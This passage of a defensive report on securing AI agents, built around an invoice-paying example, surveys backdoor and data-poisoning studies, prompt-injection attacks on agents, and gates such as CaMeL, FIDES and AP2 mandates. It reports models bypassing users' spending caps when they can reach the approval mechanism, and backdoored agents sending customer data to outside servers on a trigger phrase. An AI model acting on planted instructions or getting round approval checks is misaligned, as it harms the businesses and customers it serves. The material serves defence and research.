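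A company that needs a relay can instead have it run in attested hardware. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, AEGIS, which uses an enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code inside the enclave and signs it with a key that traces back to the hardware maker. A program on the client's side sends data only if this fingerprint matches the one it expects.

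Only the part of AEGIS that handles readable messages runs in the enclave, and it is 851 lines of code. Billing, accounts and scheduling stay outside, where the operator can manage them without access to the messages. An intruder who took over the operator's machine would not have access to them either. AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues had described and added about six milliseconds per request.

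| | Direct connection | Signed tool calls (sign-c) | Attested relay (AEGIS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to cooperate | Nobody | The model provider | The relay's operator |
| Could a relay change the tool call? | There is no relay | Yes, but the agent never acts on it | No |
| Could a relay read the traffic? | There is no relay | Yes, unless both ends add the optional encryption | No, apart from sizes, timing and account details |
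| Added delay | None | About 3 ms | About 6 ms |

Attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is harmless, so somebody has to read the 851 lines and confirm that they produce the expected fingerprint. In a small trial, Xie and colleagues planted ten violations in the code. One coding agent found eight of them and another found all ten. AEGIS passes messages on unchanged, so it can't translate between providers' formats. The design doesn't protect against physical attacks on the chip or attacks that infer its contents from side effects such as timing.

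### Backdoors in the model

None of these measures helps if somebody has tampered with the model. Companies often fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of the work it will do, which gives an attacker another chance to put in a backdoor. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that a small number of poisoned documents is enough to create one in a language model.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested the same idea on agents. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on about 4,000 records of an agent handling customer requests in a simulated shop. They then added records in which a harmless-looking phrase appeared and the agent sent the customer's details to an outside server. With 40 such records, the backdoor never worked. With 80, it worked in about 1% of tasks where the phrase appeared, and with 100, in 97.13%.

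More training data gave only limited protection. In a second test, on web browsing, the training data was about eleven times larger, but the backdoor began to work at 225 poisoned records, or 0.5% of the total. The two tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

The poisoned models did their normal work as well as clean ones, so they would have passed an ordinary acceptance test. Further training on thousands of clean examples didn't remove the backdoor, which still worked more than 90% of the time in a simulated airline's customer service and every time on the web. Training that rewarded the agent for completing tasks raised its task success rate from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the backdoor still worked almost 100% of the time. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task, which it can do while also leaking the data.

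An attacker can tamper with a model without access to its training data. Many developers collect training examples by recording a strong model's actions as it does the work. Boisvert and colleagues planted an instruction in the output of a tool that such a model used. The model followed the instruction, and its recorded actions went into the training data for a smaller model. The planted instruction fooled the smaller model in 17% of tasks before that training and in all of them afterwards.

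Something similar could happen at the manufacturer without anyone attacking its training process. If the manufacturer fine-tunes a new agent on last year's logs, in which the old agent followed instructions planted in a hundred invoices, the new agent may learn to follow them reliably.

These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The backdoor worked in 47% of tasks at 3 billion parameters and in over 99% from 7 billion up. This is a reason for concern about larger models, though the experiments did not include the big commercial ones.

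### What a buyer can check

Automatic screening of training data did poorly when Boisvert and colleagues ran four safety models over their poisoned records. The best model found only 7.8% of the shop records poisoned by hand, and flagged 51.8% of the clean ones. One model found 69.3% of the records that came from instructions planted on web pages, with no false alarms. But it missed 372 poisoned records, and a backdoor had begun to work with 225.

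A method that looks for unusual patterns inside the model caught every attack, but it also flagged at least 97% of the harmless tasks. It needs a sample of normal behaviour to compare against, and the samples in this test didn't resemble the agent's real work closely enough.

A company that trains an agent on its own logs can do better than these general screeners, because it knows what the right actions were. Ordinary code can compare each payment in the logs with the supplier record from that date and list any tool call that the task didn't require. The code has to check every call, because the shop records all came from successful runs and a filter for success would have removed none of them.

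A company that downloads a model can compare the file's fingerprint with the one the publisher provides. Like a signature on a tool call, a match shows where the file came from but not whether it is safe. The company should also ask which model the publisher started from, because a backdoor in that model can survive later training.

If the model comes through a relay, the company can check whether it is getting the model it pays for. Wu and colleagues chose 25 questions that the official model usually answers correctly and cheaper models often miss. They asked each question five times through each relay and five times through the official service. Seven of the ten cheap relays differed from the official service for at least one model, compared with two of the ten relays that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, this difference could be due to chance.

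A different score could mean that the relay has swapped the model, added instructions or changed settings. In any of these cases, the provider's published results on prompt injection may no longer apply. The test can also miss a partial swap. In simulations where GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, answered a quarter of the questions meant for GPT-6 Astra, the test detected the swap only 4% of the time. Results for some relays changed between the two rounds of testing, so one clean result isn't enough.

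The buyer of a commercial model that runs on the provider's servers can't examine its training data or parameters. The buyer can ask how the provider controls them, but has to plan for the answer being wrong. Blocking connections to unknown servers would have stopped the data leaks in these experiments, but Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could then train the model to change permissions instead, or to email the data through an approved account. For the invoice agent, a payment tool that accepts only accounts on file would keep a backdoored model from paying a stranger, though the model could still pay a genuine supplier twice.

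## Limiting which actions and values an agent may use

An action gate is a check outside the model that allows, blocks or holds a tool call before it takes effect. For example, a payment tool can accept only accounts on file. A gate treats a wrong account number the same way whether planted content, a backdoor or a relay put it there. The simplest gates take a few lines of code but can't distinguish a wrong value from a right one if both look normal. The most elaborate ones track where each value came from, but can stop an agent from finishing legitimate tasks.

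### Fixed formats and narrow tools

The most basic check is on the format of a tool call. Software rejects the call unless it names an existing tool, supplies every required value in the right type, and includes no unexpected values. For `schedule_payment`, the amount must be a positive number and the account must be a valid account number. This catches many garbled account numbers, but it doesn't catch a fraudster's account number because that number is valid.

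A format protects much better when it leaves little to choose. Choosing one of $n$ equally likely values takes $\log_2 n$ bits of information, so a ten-digit account number carries about 33 bits, enough to name any account at a bank. Choosing one of 200 approved suppliers takes fewer than 8 bits, and none of the options is a stranger. The manufacturer could therefore replace the three values in its payment tool with one:

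`pay_invoice(invoice_id=20817)`

The payment system would then look up the supplier, the amount and the account itself. Planted content that took over the agent completely could still make it pay the wrong invoice or pay too early, but the agent could not enter a new account number. This arrangement would be less flexible, since a clerk would have to handle refunds and one-off payments by hand.

A correctly formatted value can still contain text that harms other software. For example, if the agent copies a payment reference from Harlow's invoice into a database, the reference could contain an SQL injection. The usual remedy is a prepared statement, which keeps commands and data apart. *StruQ* (2024) describes this as a change from an interface that is unsafe by design to one that is safe by design. A company can use prepared statements whenever a model's text goes into a database query. Similarly,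 a web page should display the agent's text without running any code in it. These old techniques work just as well on text from a model, but they don't detect a false reference that contains no code.

### Permissions for one task at a time

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions it needs for its job. The invoice agent's login might let it read orders and supplier records and schedule payments, but not edit the records. The payment system enforces these limits, so no wording in an email can change them. But a fixed login has to cover every task the agent does, and most tasks need fewer permissions. For example, when a clerk asks for a list of overdue invoices, the agent doesn't need the payment tool.

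*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sets permissions for each task. A policy is a list of rules about tools and the values they accept, and the software blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. For instance, after the agent reads a purchase order, the model might propose a rule that limits the payment to $18,400 and the recipient to Harlow.

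A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old policy $P$ with the proposed one $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that $P$ allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any policy change that would allow something new needs approval, either from a person or under a setting chosen in advance. Planted text may fool the model that writes the policy, but it can't give the agent another tool without that approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the changes needed approval. A company can also add permanent rules that no task policy can override, such as a ban on transfers above $50,000.

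The solver compares permissions but can't determine whether a narrower policy is sensible. Suppose the first policy allows payment to any account because the clerk didn't name one. The agent then reads a fraudulent email, and the policy-writing model narrows the rule to the account in that email. The change adds no permission, so it takes effect, and the agent can now pay only the fraudster. A permanent rule that restricts payments to accounts on file would prevent this.

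### Letting one agent read and another act

The part of the system that reads an invoice doesn't need permission to pay it. In AgentSys, which Wen and colleagues built on their analysis of the agent loop, a main agent starts a separate worker agent for each tool call. The worker reads the outside content in its own context, and only values in a fixed format go back to the main agent. Ordinary code parses those values and rejects anything that doesn't fit the format.

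For Harlow's invoice, the worker would read the email and the PDF and return an invoice number, an order number and an amount. If white text in the PDF contained an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, only the worker would see it. A second check examines commands that workers try to issue.

Isolation alone held the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.19%. It also removes the advantage of early injections, since text from the first document no longer stays in the main agent's context for the rest of the task. Wen and colleagues found that no attack succeeded on tasks with more than four tool calls.

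The format is the weak point, because a free-text field such as "notes" can carry an instruction to the main agent. A company should therefore use as few of these fields as it can. Separating the two agents keeps outside text from redirecting the one that pays, but it doesn't check the values, and a false amount or account number can fit even a strict format.

### Checking calls against a plan

Another approach is to record the expected steps before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. In *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a planning model turns the user's request into a sequence of tools and a checklist for the values each tool should receive. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London and the agent tries to book one from London to New York, the tool matches the plan but the values fail the checklist.

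An agent held to a rigid plan completes far fewer tasks. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, the plan and checklist alone cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to 2.1%, but also lowered the task completion rate from 63.6% to 43.2%. The completion rate barely changed for tasks of one or two steps but dropped sharply for tasks of three or more, because an agent often has to read something before it can tell what to do next.

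DRIFT therefore allows some departures from the plan. Extra steps that only read data go ahead. If an extra step would change data or contact an outsider, a model decides whether it serves the user's request. If it doesn't, the software asks the user. This brought completion back up to 58.5%, but it also raised the attack success rate to 5.4%. Adding the isolator, which masks suspicious instructions in tool results, lowered that rate again.

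For routine work, a company may prefer to fix the agent's plan and protect it with a signature. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which an employee signs a list of steps in advance. Each step includes a fingerprint of the next, so nobody can alter or reorder them unnoticed. Software releases the steps one at a time and carries out a tool call only if its values fit the current step. In the paper's tests, the attack success rate fell to near zero. The design excludes agents that explore freely, but it suits repetitive work such as a weekly payment run.

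These checks all work best when the attack requires a tool or step that the task doesn't. Task tampering changes only a value, so it requires no extra tool or step, and the clerk's request usually doesn't name an amount or account that the gate could compare with the tampered one. When Zhang and colleagues tested such attacks, DRIFT and Progent blocked between 0 and 9.7% of the tampered calls, and every block came from a rule about values. To block the rest, a gate needs information about where the account number came from.

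### Labelling each value with its source

Provenance is a record of which source a value came from. CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) and Microsoft's FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025) both enforce rules about provenance. They build on Simon Willison's 2023 idea, in which one model plans and uses tools while a second, isolated model without tools reads untrusted text.

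A run goes roughly like this:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions. In CaMeL, it writes the whole plan as a short program, in what *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes as a restricted subset of Python. In FIDES, it chooses one call at a time.
2. When a tool returns untrusted content, the software stores it in a variable. The planning model receives only the variable's name, such as `#email_1`.
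3. If the task needs a fact from that content, the isolated model reads it and returns the fact, which goes into another variable.
4. Each value carries a label for its source, and the label stays with it.
5. Before a consequential tool runs, ordinary code compares the labels on the call with the company's policy.

In the simplest version there are two labels, trusted ($\mathbf{T}$) and untrusted ($\mathbf{U}$). A value $z$ that the software computes from $x$ and $y$ gets the combined label

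$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \qquad \text{where } \mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}.$$

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. If the planning model reads untrusted text, all its later decisions are untrusted too, so the software hides that text from it in variables.

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay Harlow's newest invoice and doesn't say which account to use. The company labels orders and supplier records as trusted and emails as untrusted. Its payment policy requires the decision to pay, the supplier, the amount and the account to come from trusted sources, but the payment reference can come from anywhere. A fraudster has emailed an invoice in Harlow's name with an account ending in 9026. The agent's plan takes the account from that email in the first run and from the supplier record in the second.

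| Part of the payment call | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | Clerk's request, trusted | Clerk's request, trusted |
| Supplier | Clerk's request, trusted | Clerk's request, trusted |
| Amount | Harlow's open order, trusted | Harlow's open order, trusted |
| Payment reference | Email, untrusted but allowed | Email, untrusted but allowed |
| Account | 9026 from the email, untrusted | 4471 from the supplier record, trusted |
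| What the gate does | Blocks the payment | Lets the payment through |

In the first run, the gate blocks the payment without any information about who owns account 9026, so it would also block it if Harlow really had changed banks. In the second run, the isolated model still reads the fraudster's text, but that text can at most corrupt the reference. The money goes to Harlow, but because the fraudster's email prompted the payment, a separate check must still confirm that Harlow is owed anything.

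The second run works because the clerk gave the supplier's name, Harlow. If the clerk had asked the agent to pay all new invoices, the agent would have had to take the supplier's name from the email and use it to look up the record. FIDES labels a tool's result based on both the data the tool read and the inputs it was given, so a record found with an untrusted name is untrusted, and so is the account in it. This matters because an attacker who can choose which record the agent opens can get the wrong supplier paid even when the record is accurate.

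FIDES offers a way around this problem. Its labels also record how much information a value can carry, and a policy may accept an untrusted value if it is a yes or no, or a choice from a short list such as the approved suppliers. This limits the attacker to a few possible values, but choosing among them can still be enough to do harm. For example, if the value records whether the goods have arrived, a false "yes" releases the payment.

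CaMeL and FIDES differ most when the next step depends on what a document contains, as when a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list in an email. CaMeL's plan can't depend on tool results, so it can't do this task. In FIDES, the planning model can read the list by opening the variable that stores it, but it can then no longer take consequential actions without approval.

### What provenance tracking costs

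With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Under those policies, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length. The effect of security on task completion therefore depends partly on how well the planning model handles variables it can't read. Current models are much better than GPT-4o or o1.

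*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares its own system with CaMeL. CaMeL blocked every attack, but each task took about nine times as long as with no defence. It completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to these systems. The tests count a task as failed as soon as the gate would need a person's approval, while the undefended agent takes every action without asking. In practice, companies often require approval for all consequential actions, and labels can show which of them don't need it. The study, also from Microsoft, builds an agent called Prudentia on FIDES. Prudentia's planning model is given the labels and policies, so it can avoid opening untrusted text too early. Prudentia completed up to 9%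 more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human help.

How much usefulness an agent loses under a fixed plan depends on its job. An invoice agent that mostly follows the same five steps loses little. An agent that assists an executive has to act on whatever arrives in the mailbox, so it could lose most of its usefulness.

### Asking whether this source may set this value

A supplier has authority over some of the values in its invoice but not others, so two labels are too few for most invoices. Wang and colleagues' system, AuthGraph, instead sets a rule for each important value.

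In AuthGraph, a planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside content. It then lists the tool calls it expects and, for each important value, the tools whose results may supply that value. In the paper's example, a user wants a flight and a hotel, and an attacker has planted a flight code, EVIL-123, in a hotel listing. The rule for booking a flight accepts codes only from the flight search. The software searches those results, finds FL-456 and FL-789 but no EVIL-123, and blocks the booking. Without this check on sources, the success rate of attacks against AuthGraph on AgentDojo rose from 1% to 18%.

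The equivalent rule for the manufacturer would allow account numbers only from the supplier-record tool. The company wouldn't need a model to write this rule, because finance has already listed the authoritative source for each value in its table of actions.

AuthGraph looks for an exact match first and calls a model only if it finds none, which avoids about 60% of model calls. But it searches everything the permitted tool returned, so if a clerk once pasted a fraudster's email into the notes on Harlow's record, the fraudster's account number in that email would probably pass. A company can avoid this by checking against the account field alone. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their check passes whenever an attacker has corrupted the permitted source itself.

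Rules that come from the user's request can fail when the request leaves the decision to a document. If a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, the amount and the account have to come from the bill. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a bill with an extra line asking the reader to send the same amount to a second account as a service charge. That second payment would use the right tool and take its details from the right source.

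ARGUS checks whether the evidence supports the agent's action. It splits each document into passages and marks a passage as anomalous if it conflicts with the task or if nothing the agent read earlier supports it. When the agent proposes a consequential action, ARGUS traces each value to the passages behind it. If any of those passages is anomalous, it checks whether the others would justify the value. It also checks that the action is still the kind the user asked for. The service charge fails because only the extra line supports it, but the bill itself passes.

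To test this, Weng and colleagues wrote 320 attacks for tasks in which the agent has to rely on documents. ARGUS cut the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 87.5% of its tasks with ARGUS and 92.5% without it. People then rewrote the attacks, knowing the full design of ARGUS and why each earlier version had failed. The overall success rate rose only to 5.9%, but the rate for attacks that arrived in a message from another agent rose from 2.5% to 15%. Each rewritten attack was tried only once, so this test was less demanding than the repeated searches that broke 12 other defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

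ARGUS relies on a language model for every one of these judgements, so its gate is less firm than a comparison of labels in code. One of the successful attacks also shows a limit that a better model wouldn't remove. The attacker forged a whole invoice, which made the attacker's account the only one in evidence. Every link from the document to the payment was sound, and the document was false. (A separate system, also called Argus, is unrelated. Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, designed it for agents that run commands on a computer, and it blocks operations at the level of the operating system.)

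### Results on the same benchmark

Nearly all of these systems have results on AgentDojo. The figures below come from each system's own developers, except those for CaMeL, which Wang and colleagues measured.

| System | Attack success rate, undefended and defended | Tasks completed without an attack, undefended and defended |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSys | 0.8% defended | 63.5% and 64.4% |
| Progent | 39.9% and 1.0% | Little change |
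| DRIFT | 30.7% and 1.4% | 63.6% and 57.3% |
| CaMeL | 40% and 0% | 79% and 53% |
| FIDES | 0% defended | 6.3% fewer than a basic agent when neither has policy checks |
| AuthGraph | 40% and 1% | 79% and 76% |
| ARGUS | 38.1% and 5.0% | 65.0% and 69.0% |

The table is a poor basis for ranking these systems because their developers used different models, mostly GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, and rival teams often report worse results for the same system. For example, Li and colleagues measured a 9.4% attack success rate for Progent, while its developers report 1.0%.

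Most of AgentDojo's attacks also involve getting the agent to do something unrelated to its task, which is the easiest kind of attack for a gate to catch. A manufacturer worried about a changed account number therefore learns little from the difference between 0% and 1% on AgentDojo.

The systems differ much more on more open-ended work. When Wang and colleagues ran the AgentDyn tests with GPT-4o, the undefended agent completed 53% of its tasks, AuthGraph 51%, DRIFT 30% and Progent 7%.

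### Accounting rules as gates

Finance departments already have rules against false invoices, and ordinary code with no language model can apply several of them to an agent's tool calls before they run. The code needs to fetch the company's records itself, because an agent under attack could give it a false copy.

The best known is the three-way match, which compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. Let $B$, $O$ and $R$ be the quantities that the supplier has billed, the company has ordered and the warehouse has received so far on one order. If the company has already paid for $P$ units and the order sets a price $p$ per unit, the most it should pay now is

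$$p \times \big(\min(B, O, R) - P\big).$$

Harlow bills $18,400 for 400 cartons at $46 each, but the warehouse has received only 380. The gate allows $17,480, regardless of any surcharges or revised totals on the invoice. If the same bill comes in again under a new invoice number, the total billed, $B$, rises to 800 cartons, but the gate allows no further payment because the company has already paid for the 380 it received. This prevents duplicate payments, which a compromised agent could still make if it were restricted only to paying genuine suppliers.

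Matching doesn't check the bank account. It also needs a delivery record, which consultants and haulage firms may not produce. The record has to come from the warehouse, because if an agent can fill in a missing delivery from a supplier's email, the supplier can confirm its own bill. Some companies also accept small differences to avoid arguing over rounding, and a 2% tolerance on Harlow's invoice would let an attacker add $368 each time.

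With an approved supplier list, the agent names the supplier and the payment system uses the bank account that finance has confirmed. A fraudster who invents a company then can't get paid, however convincing the invoice is. The list doesn't help if somebody has already approved the fake company, or if the agent picks the wrong supplier from it.

Limits reduce the loss when every other control has failed. A limit of $50,000 per payment would stop a single fake invoice for $88,000, but not two for $44,000, so the gate also needs daily limits for each supplier and for the agent as a whole. The agent's overall limit matters most in the worst case, when the same wording diverts 100 payments of $8,000. If they all fall on one day and that limit is $120,000, at most 15 go through before payments stop and someone investigates.

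The code that enforces a daily limit has to subtract each payment from the remaining allowance when it accepts the call. If it waits for the bank's confirmation, ten calls in the same second could each be checked against the full allowance. A patient attacker can still stay below any limit, as the operators of the fake licence site may have been trying to do with their $3 charge.

None of the studies above tested these accounting rules against planted content, so there is no attack success rate to compare with the others. For a narrow job like accounts payable, the rules are probably still a better place to start than provenance tracking. They check the amount and the account against records that an invoice can't change, and they block few honest payments if those records are accurate and complete. Provenance tracking is more useful for agents whose tasks vary too much for anyone to write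 such rules in advance.

All these gates depend on accurate records. Suppose a fraudster phones a clerk, poses as Harlow and gets the account on file changed to 9026. Harlow's next invoice is genuine and matches the order and the delivery. Harlow is on the approved list, and the amount is within every limit. FIDES finds a trusted label on the account, AuthGraph finds the right source and ARGUS finds supporting evidence, so the agent pays the fraudster.

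Costa and colleagues describe a richer label that lists everyone who might have influenced a value. If a clerk copied an account number from an email or a phone call, the label would list the sender or caller as a possible influence, and the gate could refuse the number. But this works only if someone records where the number came from when it enters the system. A cruder rule needs only the date when a supplier's bank details last changed. After any change, the payment system holds the next payment until someone has called the supplier on the phone number that was on file before the change.

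## Approving payments and other actions that are hard to reverse

An action gate can hold a payment, such as the first one after a supplier's bank details change, but somebody then has to decide whether to release it. People are slow, and they check less carefully as requests pile up, so a company has to limit which actions need their approval. It also has to show them something more reliable than the agent's description of the action.

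### Choosing which actions to hold

An approval is worth its cost when

$$r \times d \times L > c.$$

Here $r$ is the chance that an action is wrong despite passing the automatic checks, and $d$ is the share of wrong actions that the approver catches. $L$ is the loss from a wrong action, and $c$ is the cost of the review, including any delay. A large or irreversible action has a high $L$. A new action has a high $r$, because a fraudster nearly always needs the company to pay an account it has never paid before.

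Some invented figures show how much novelty matters. The manufacturer pays 10,000 invoices a year, and one diverted payment gets past its automatic checks, so $r$ is 1 in 10,000. A clerk who costs $40 an hour takes five minutes to review a payment and catches half of the bad ones. Reviewing an $8,000 payment therefore costs $3.33 and saves 40 cents on average. The review would break even on a payment of about $67,000, which is more than the payment system allows in one transfer.

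The manufacturer also gets 50 requests a year to change a supplier's bank account, and one of them is fraudulent. A clerk who spends 20 minutes phoning the supplier catches 90% of the frauds. If the request concerns the haulage firm, a false account would cost the manufacturer $40,000 before anyone noticed. The call costs $13 and saves $720 on average, which is over 50 times its cost. The routine review saves only about an eighth of its cost.

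The formula deals only in averages, so a company that could not afford to lose $50,000 in one go should still hold its largest payments. For the manufacturer, the rules might look like this:

| Action | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly payment to the haulage firm, account unchanged | Goes ahead | Familiar account, and software checks the amount |
| More than $30,000 in a day to one familiar supplier | One approver | The loss would be too large to leave to averages |
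| First payment to a new supplier | Waits until someone has phoned the supplier | New account, and the money is hard to recover |
| Change to a supplier's bank account | Phone call and a second approver | The error would repeat with every invoice |
| Document sent to an address not on file | One approver | Nobody can take it back |
| Draft reply left for a clerk | Goes ahead | The clerk reads it before sending |

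Delay usually costs little in accounts payable. At 5% interest, paying Harlow's $18,400 invoice one day late costs the supplier about $2.50. Missing a 2% early-payment discount would cost the manufacturer $368, which is a reason to start the review when the invoice arrives rather than on the day payment is due, but not a reason to skip it. The fake invoices in the October 2026 campaign offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. If a company skips its checks to meet such deadlines, a fraudster can avoid the checks by setting one.

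A refund agent that handles 40 cases an hour is harder to slow down because customers are waiting. For that agent, it makes more sense to cap the size of the refunds it can grant alone and hold only the larger ones.

### Giving the approver independent evidence

If the agent asks a clerk to approve "Harlow's invoice, which matches the order", the clerk is judging the agent's description. Text planted in the invoice may have changed both that description and the account number. A relay could also rewrite the description, because the proposed signatures on model answers cover the tool call but not the text that people read.

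The payment system, rather than the agent, should build the approval screen. It can take the recipient, amount and account from the pending tool call, and use its own records to show the account on file and when it was last changed. A clerk who sees that the recipient's account changed yesterday has a reason to stop. The agent's explanation can appear further down, labelled as coming from the agent.

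The approval also has to apply to exactly what the clerk saw. The system can store a fingerprint of the held call and release only a call that matches it. Otherwise an agent could get approval for $1,840 and then send $18,400.

The clerk has to answer through a channel that the agent cannot use. A button gives no protection if the agent can operate the clerk's browser, nor does a message the agent can read. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten frontier models bypassed users' spending caps when they could access the means of approving a change, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). A separate phone or a physical security key works better if the agent cannot access it.

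### Approval fatigue

Coding agents ask for permission often, so they provide some of the best data on how people respond. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. Even a careful user would approve most of them, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Many people also turn the prompts off. They were off in most of the Codex sessions that reached decoy relays set up by Liu and colleagues, although people who use such relays may be less cautious than most.

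An approval rate gives almost no information about $d$, the share of bad requests that people catch. A clerk who approved all 10,000 of the manufacturer's payments without reading them would be right 99.99% of the time. The clerk would probably never learn of the one mistake from the approval screen, and so would have little reason to start reading the requests.

People also rely too much on automated advice when they do have other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people do a simulated flight task, and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted it. The study didn't test payment approvals, but a clerk who sees "matches purchase order" beside a payment is in a similar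 position.

The obvious remedy is to request approval less often. If the manufacturer requires it only for its 50 account changes and a few dozen large payments, the clerk gets about two requests a week and has time to make a phone call. Provenance labels can reduce the number further by identifying payments in which every value came from a trusted record.

Requiring information that the clerk can't supply without checking also helps. For an account change, the form could ask for the new account number that the supplier gave over the phone, and the software could compare it with the number in the request. The company can estimate $d$ by occasionally adding a fake request and recording whether anyone rejects it.

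### Call-backs, second approvers and holding periods

Before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, an employee should phone the supplier on a number that the company had before the request arrived. The staff in the AFP survey who called the number in the fraudulent email could only get the false details confirmed. The employee should place the call rather than accept one, because anyone can phone in and claim to be Harlow. Harlow should then read out the new account number, because a busy bookkeeper there may just say yes to a number the employee reads out.

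The phone number needs as much protection as the account number. If the agent can edit contact details, planted text could get it to change Harlow's phone number in March and its account number in April. An employee who followed the rules and called back in April would then reach the fraudster. The agent should not have permission to edit either number, and if the phone number changed recently, the employee should use the one in an older record, such as the signed contract.

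Most companies already have a policy for verifying such changes, but staff don't always follow it. The payment system can enforce the policy by refusing the change until an employee has recorded the number called, the time and the name of the person who answered.

A second approver helps only if that person does some checking of their own. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the chances that each approver misses a fraud, and let $s$ be the share of cases in which the second simply trusts the first. The chance that both miss it is

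$$m_1 \times \big(s + (1 - s)\,m_2\big).$$

If two approvers each miss 20% of bad payment requests and work independently, together they miss 4%. If the second approver simply trusts the first's decision half the time, they miss 12%. The company can reduce this reliance by giving them different jobs. For example, one phones the supplier, and the other compares the supplier's contract with the payment screen before the two have spoken.

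If an action needs approval from two people, an agent can't be either of them. The company should also check which logins the agent uses, because an agent with both approvers' permissions could give both approvals itself.

A holding period catches some of the frauds that fool the caller. The manufacturer could delay the first payment to a changed account by two working days and tell Harlow about the change through its old contact details. If Harlow never asked for the change, somebody there has two days to object. The fraudster may control Harlow's mailbox, so the manufacturer should send a text message or letter as well as an email. If the period ends without a confirmed call-back, the payment should stay on hold, because otherwise an attacker would only have to wait for its automatic release.

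### How Google's payment mandates work

The same ideas appear in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025 for agents that shop. It centres on the mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised. Merchants, digital wallets and payment processors can each check a mandate without trusting the agent that delivers it.

The first version of AP2 had three kinds of mandate. If a clerk asks an agent to buy an office printer and stays to approve the purchase, it works roughly like this:

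1. The agent writes down what it understands the clerk to want. This is the Intent Mandate, and the clerk confirms it.
2. The agent sends it to the merchant's agent, which prepares a Cart Mandate with the exact printer, price and delivery details. The merchant signs this to commit itself to the sale.
3. The agent gets the clerk's payment options from a credentials provider, such as a digital wallet, and the clerk chooses one.
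4. The agent prepares a Payment Mandate and sends the clerk to a trusted screen that shows the purchase.
5. The clerk confirms, and the clerk's device signs the approval, typically with a key stored in its hardware.
6. The merchant's payment processor uses the signed Payment Mandate to get the payment details from the wallet and takes the money.

The merchant, wallet or bank can also require the clerk to complete an extra check on a trusted screen, such as entering a one-time code.

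The signing step comes close to an independent approval, because the clerk sees a cart that the merchant has signed and approves it with a key the agent doesn't hold. If someone later alters the price or the delivery address, the signature no longer matches. But the agent chooses the printer before the clerk sees the cart. In one of the protocol's examples, an agent picks blue shoes when the user wanted red, and the user approves them anyway. The signed cart then serves as evidence that the user agreed.

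### A valid signature on a manipulated choice

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested how easily an attacker could influence the choice of product in *Whispers of Wealth*, first posted in January. They built the purchase process above from four agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked for outdoor basketball shoes. They ran ten trials with ordinary product descriptions and ten in which one description contained a hidden instruction to rank that product first.

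With the hidden instruction, the agent put the attacker's product first all ten times, whereas it never put an irrelevant product first with the ordinary descriptions. In six of those ten, the product clearly conflicted with the user's wishes, such as a preferred brand. The attacker needed no access to keys or signatures, and all the mandates would be valid if the user then approved the shoes.

In ten more trials, Debi and colleagues played a dishonest user who tried to access other customers' data. The agent disclosed another account's details in two trials and made a partial attempt in three others. In one failure, it accepted the user's claim to be someone else and fetched that person's data without checking. A trusted screen wouldn't prevent such a leak, because it happens before there is anything to approve.

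Ten trials of one shopping task give only a rough idea of the rates. Ten successes out of ten could reflect any true rate above about 70%, and two out of ten could reflect anything from 3% to 56%. The study also scored the ranking rather than the final purchase, so it doesn't show how many users would have noticed the wrong shoes in the cart. It does show that a mandate leaves out why the agent recommended those shoes. The signature proves only that the user approved them and that nobody changed the order afterwards.

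### What version 0.2 changed

Google released version 0.2 of its Agent Payments Protocol in April 2026 and announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was giving the protocol to the alliance, an industry body that develops open standards. An alliance working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using the protocol as a starting point for payment specifications.

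AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces the three mandates with two. A Checkout Mandate tells the merchant what the user agreed to buy, and a Payment Mandate tells the wallet and the payment processor what the user agreed to pay. Both contain a fingerprint of the same merchant-signed checkout $J$:

$$h_{\text{checkout}} = h_{\text{payment}} = H(J).$$

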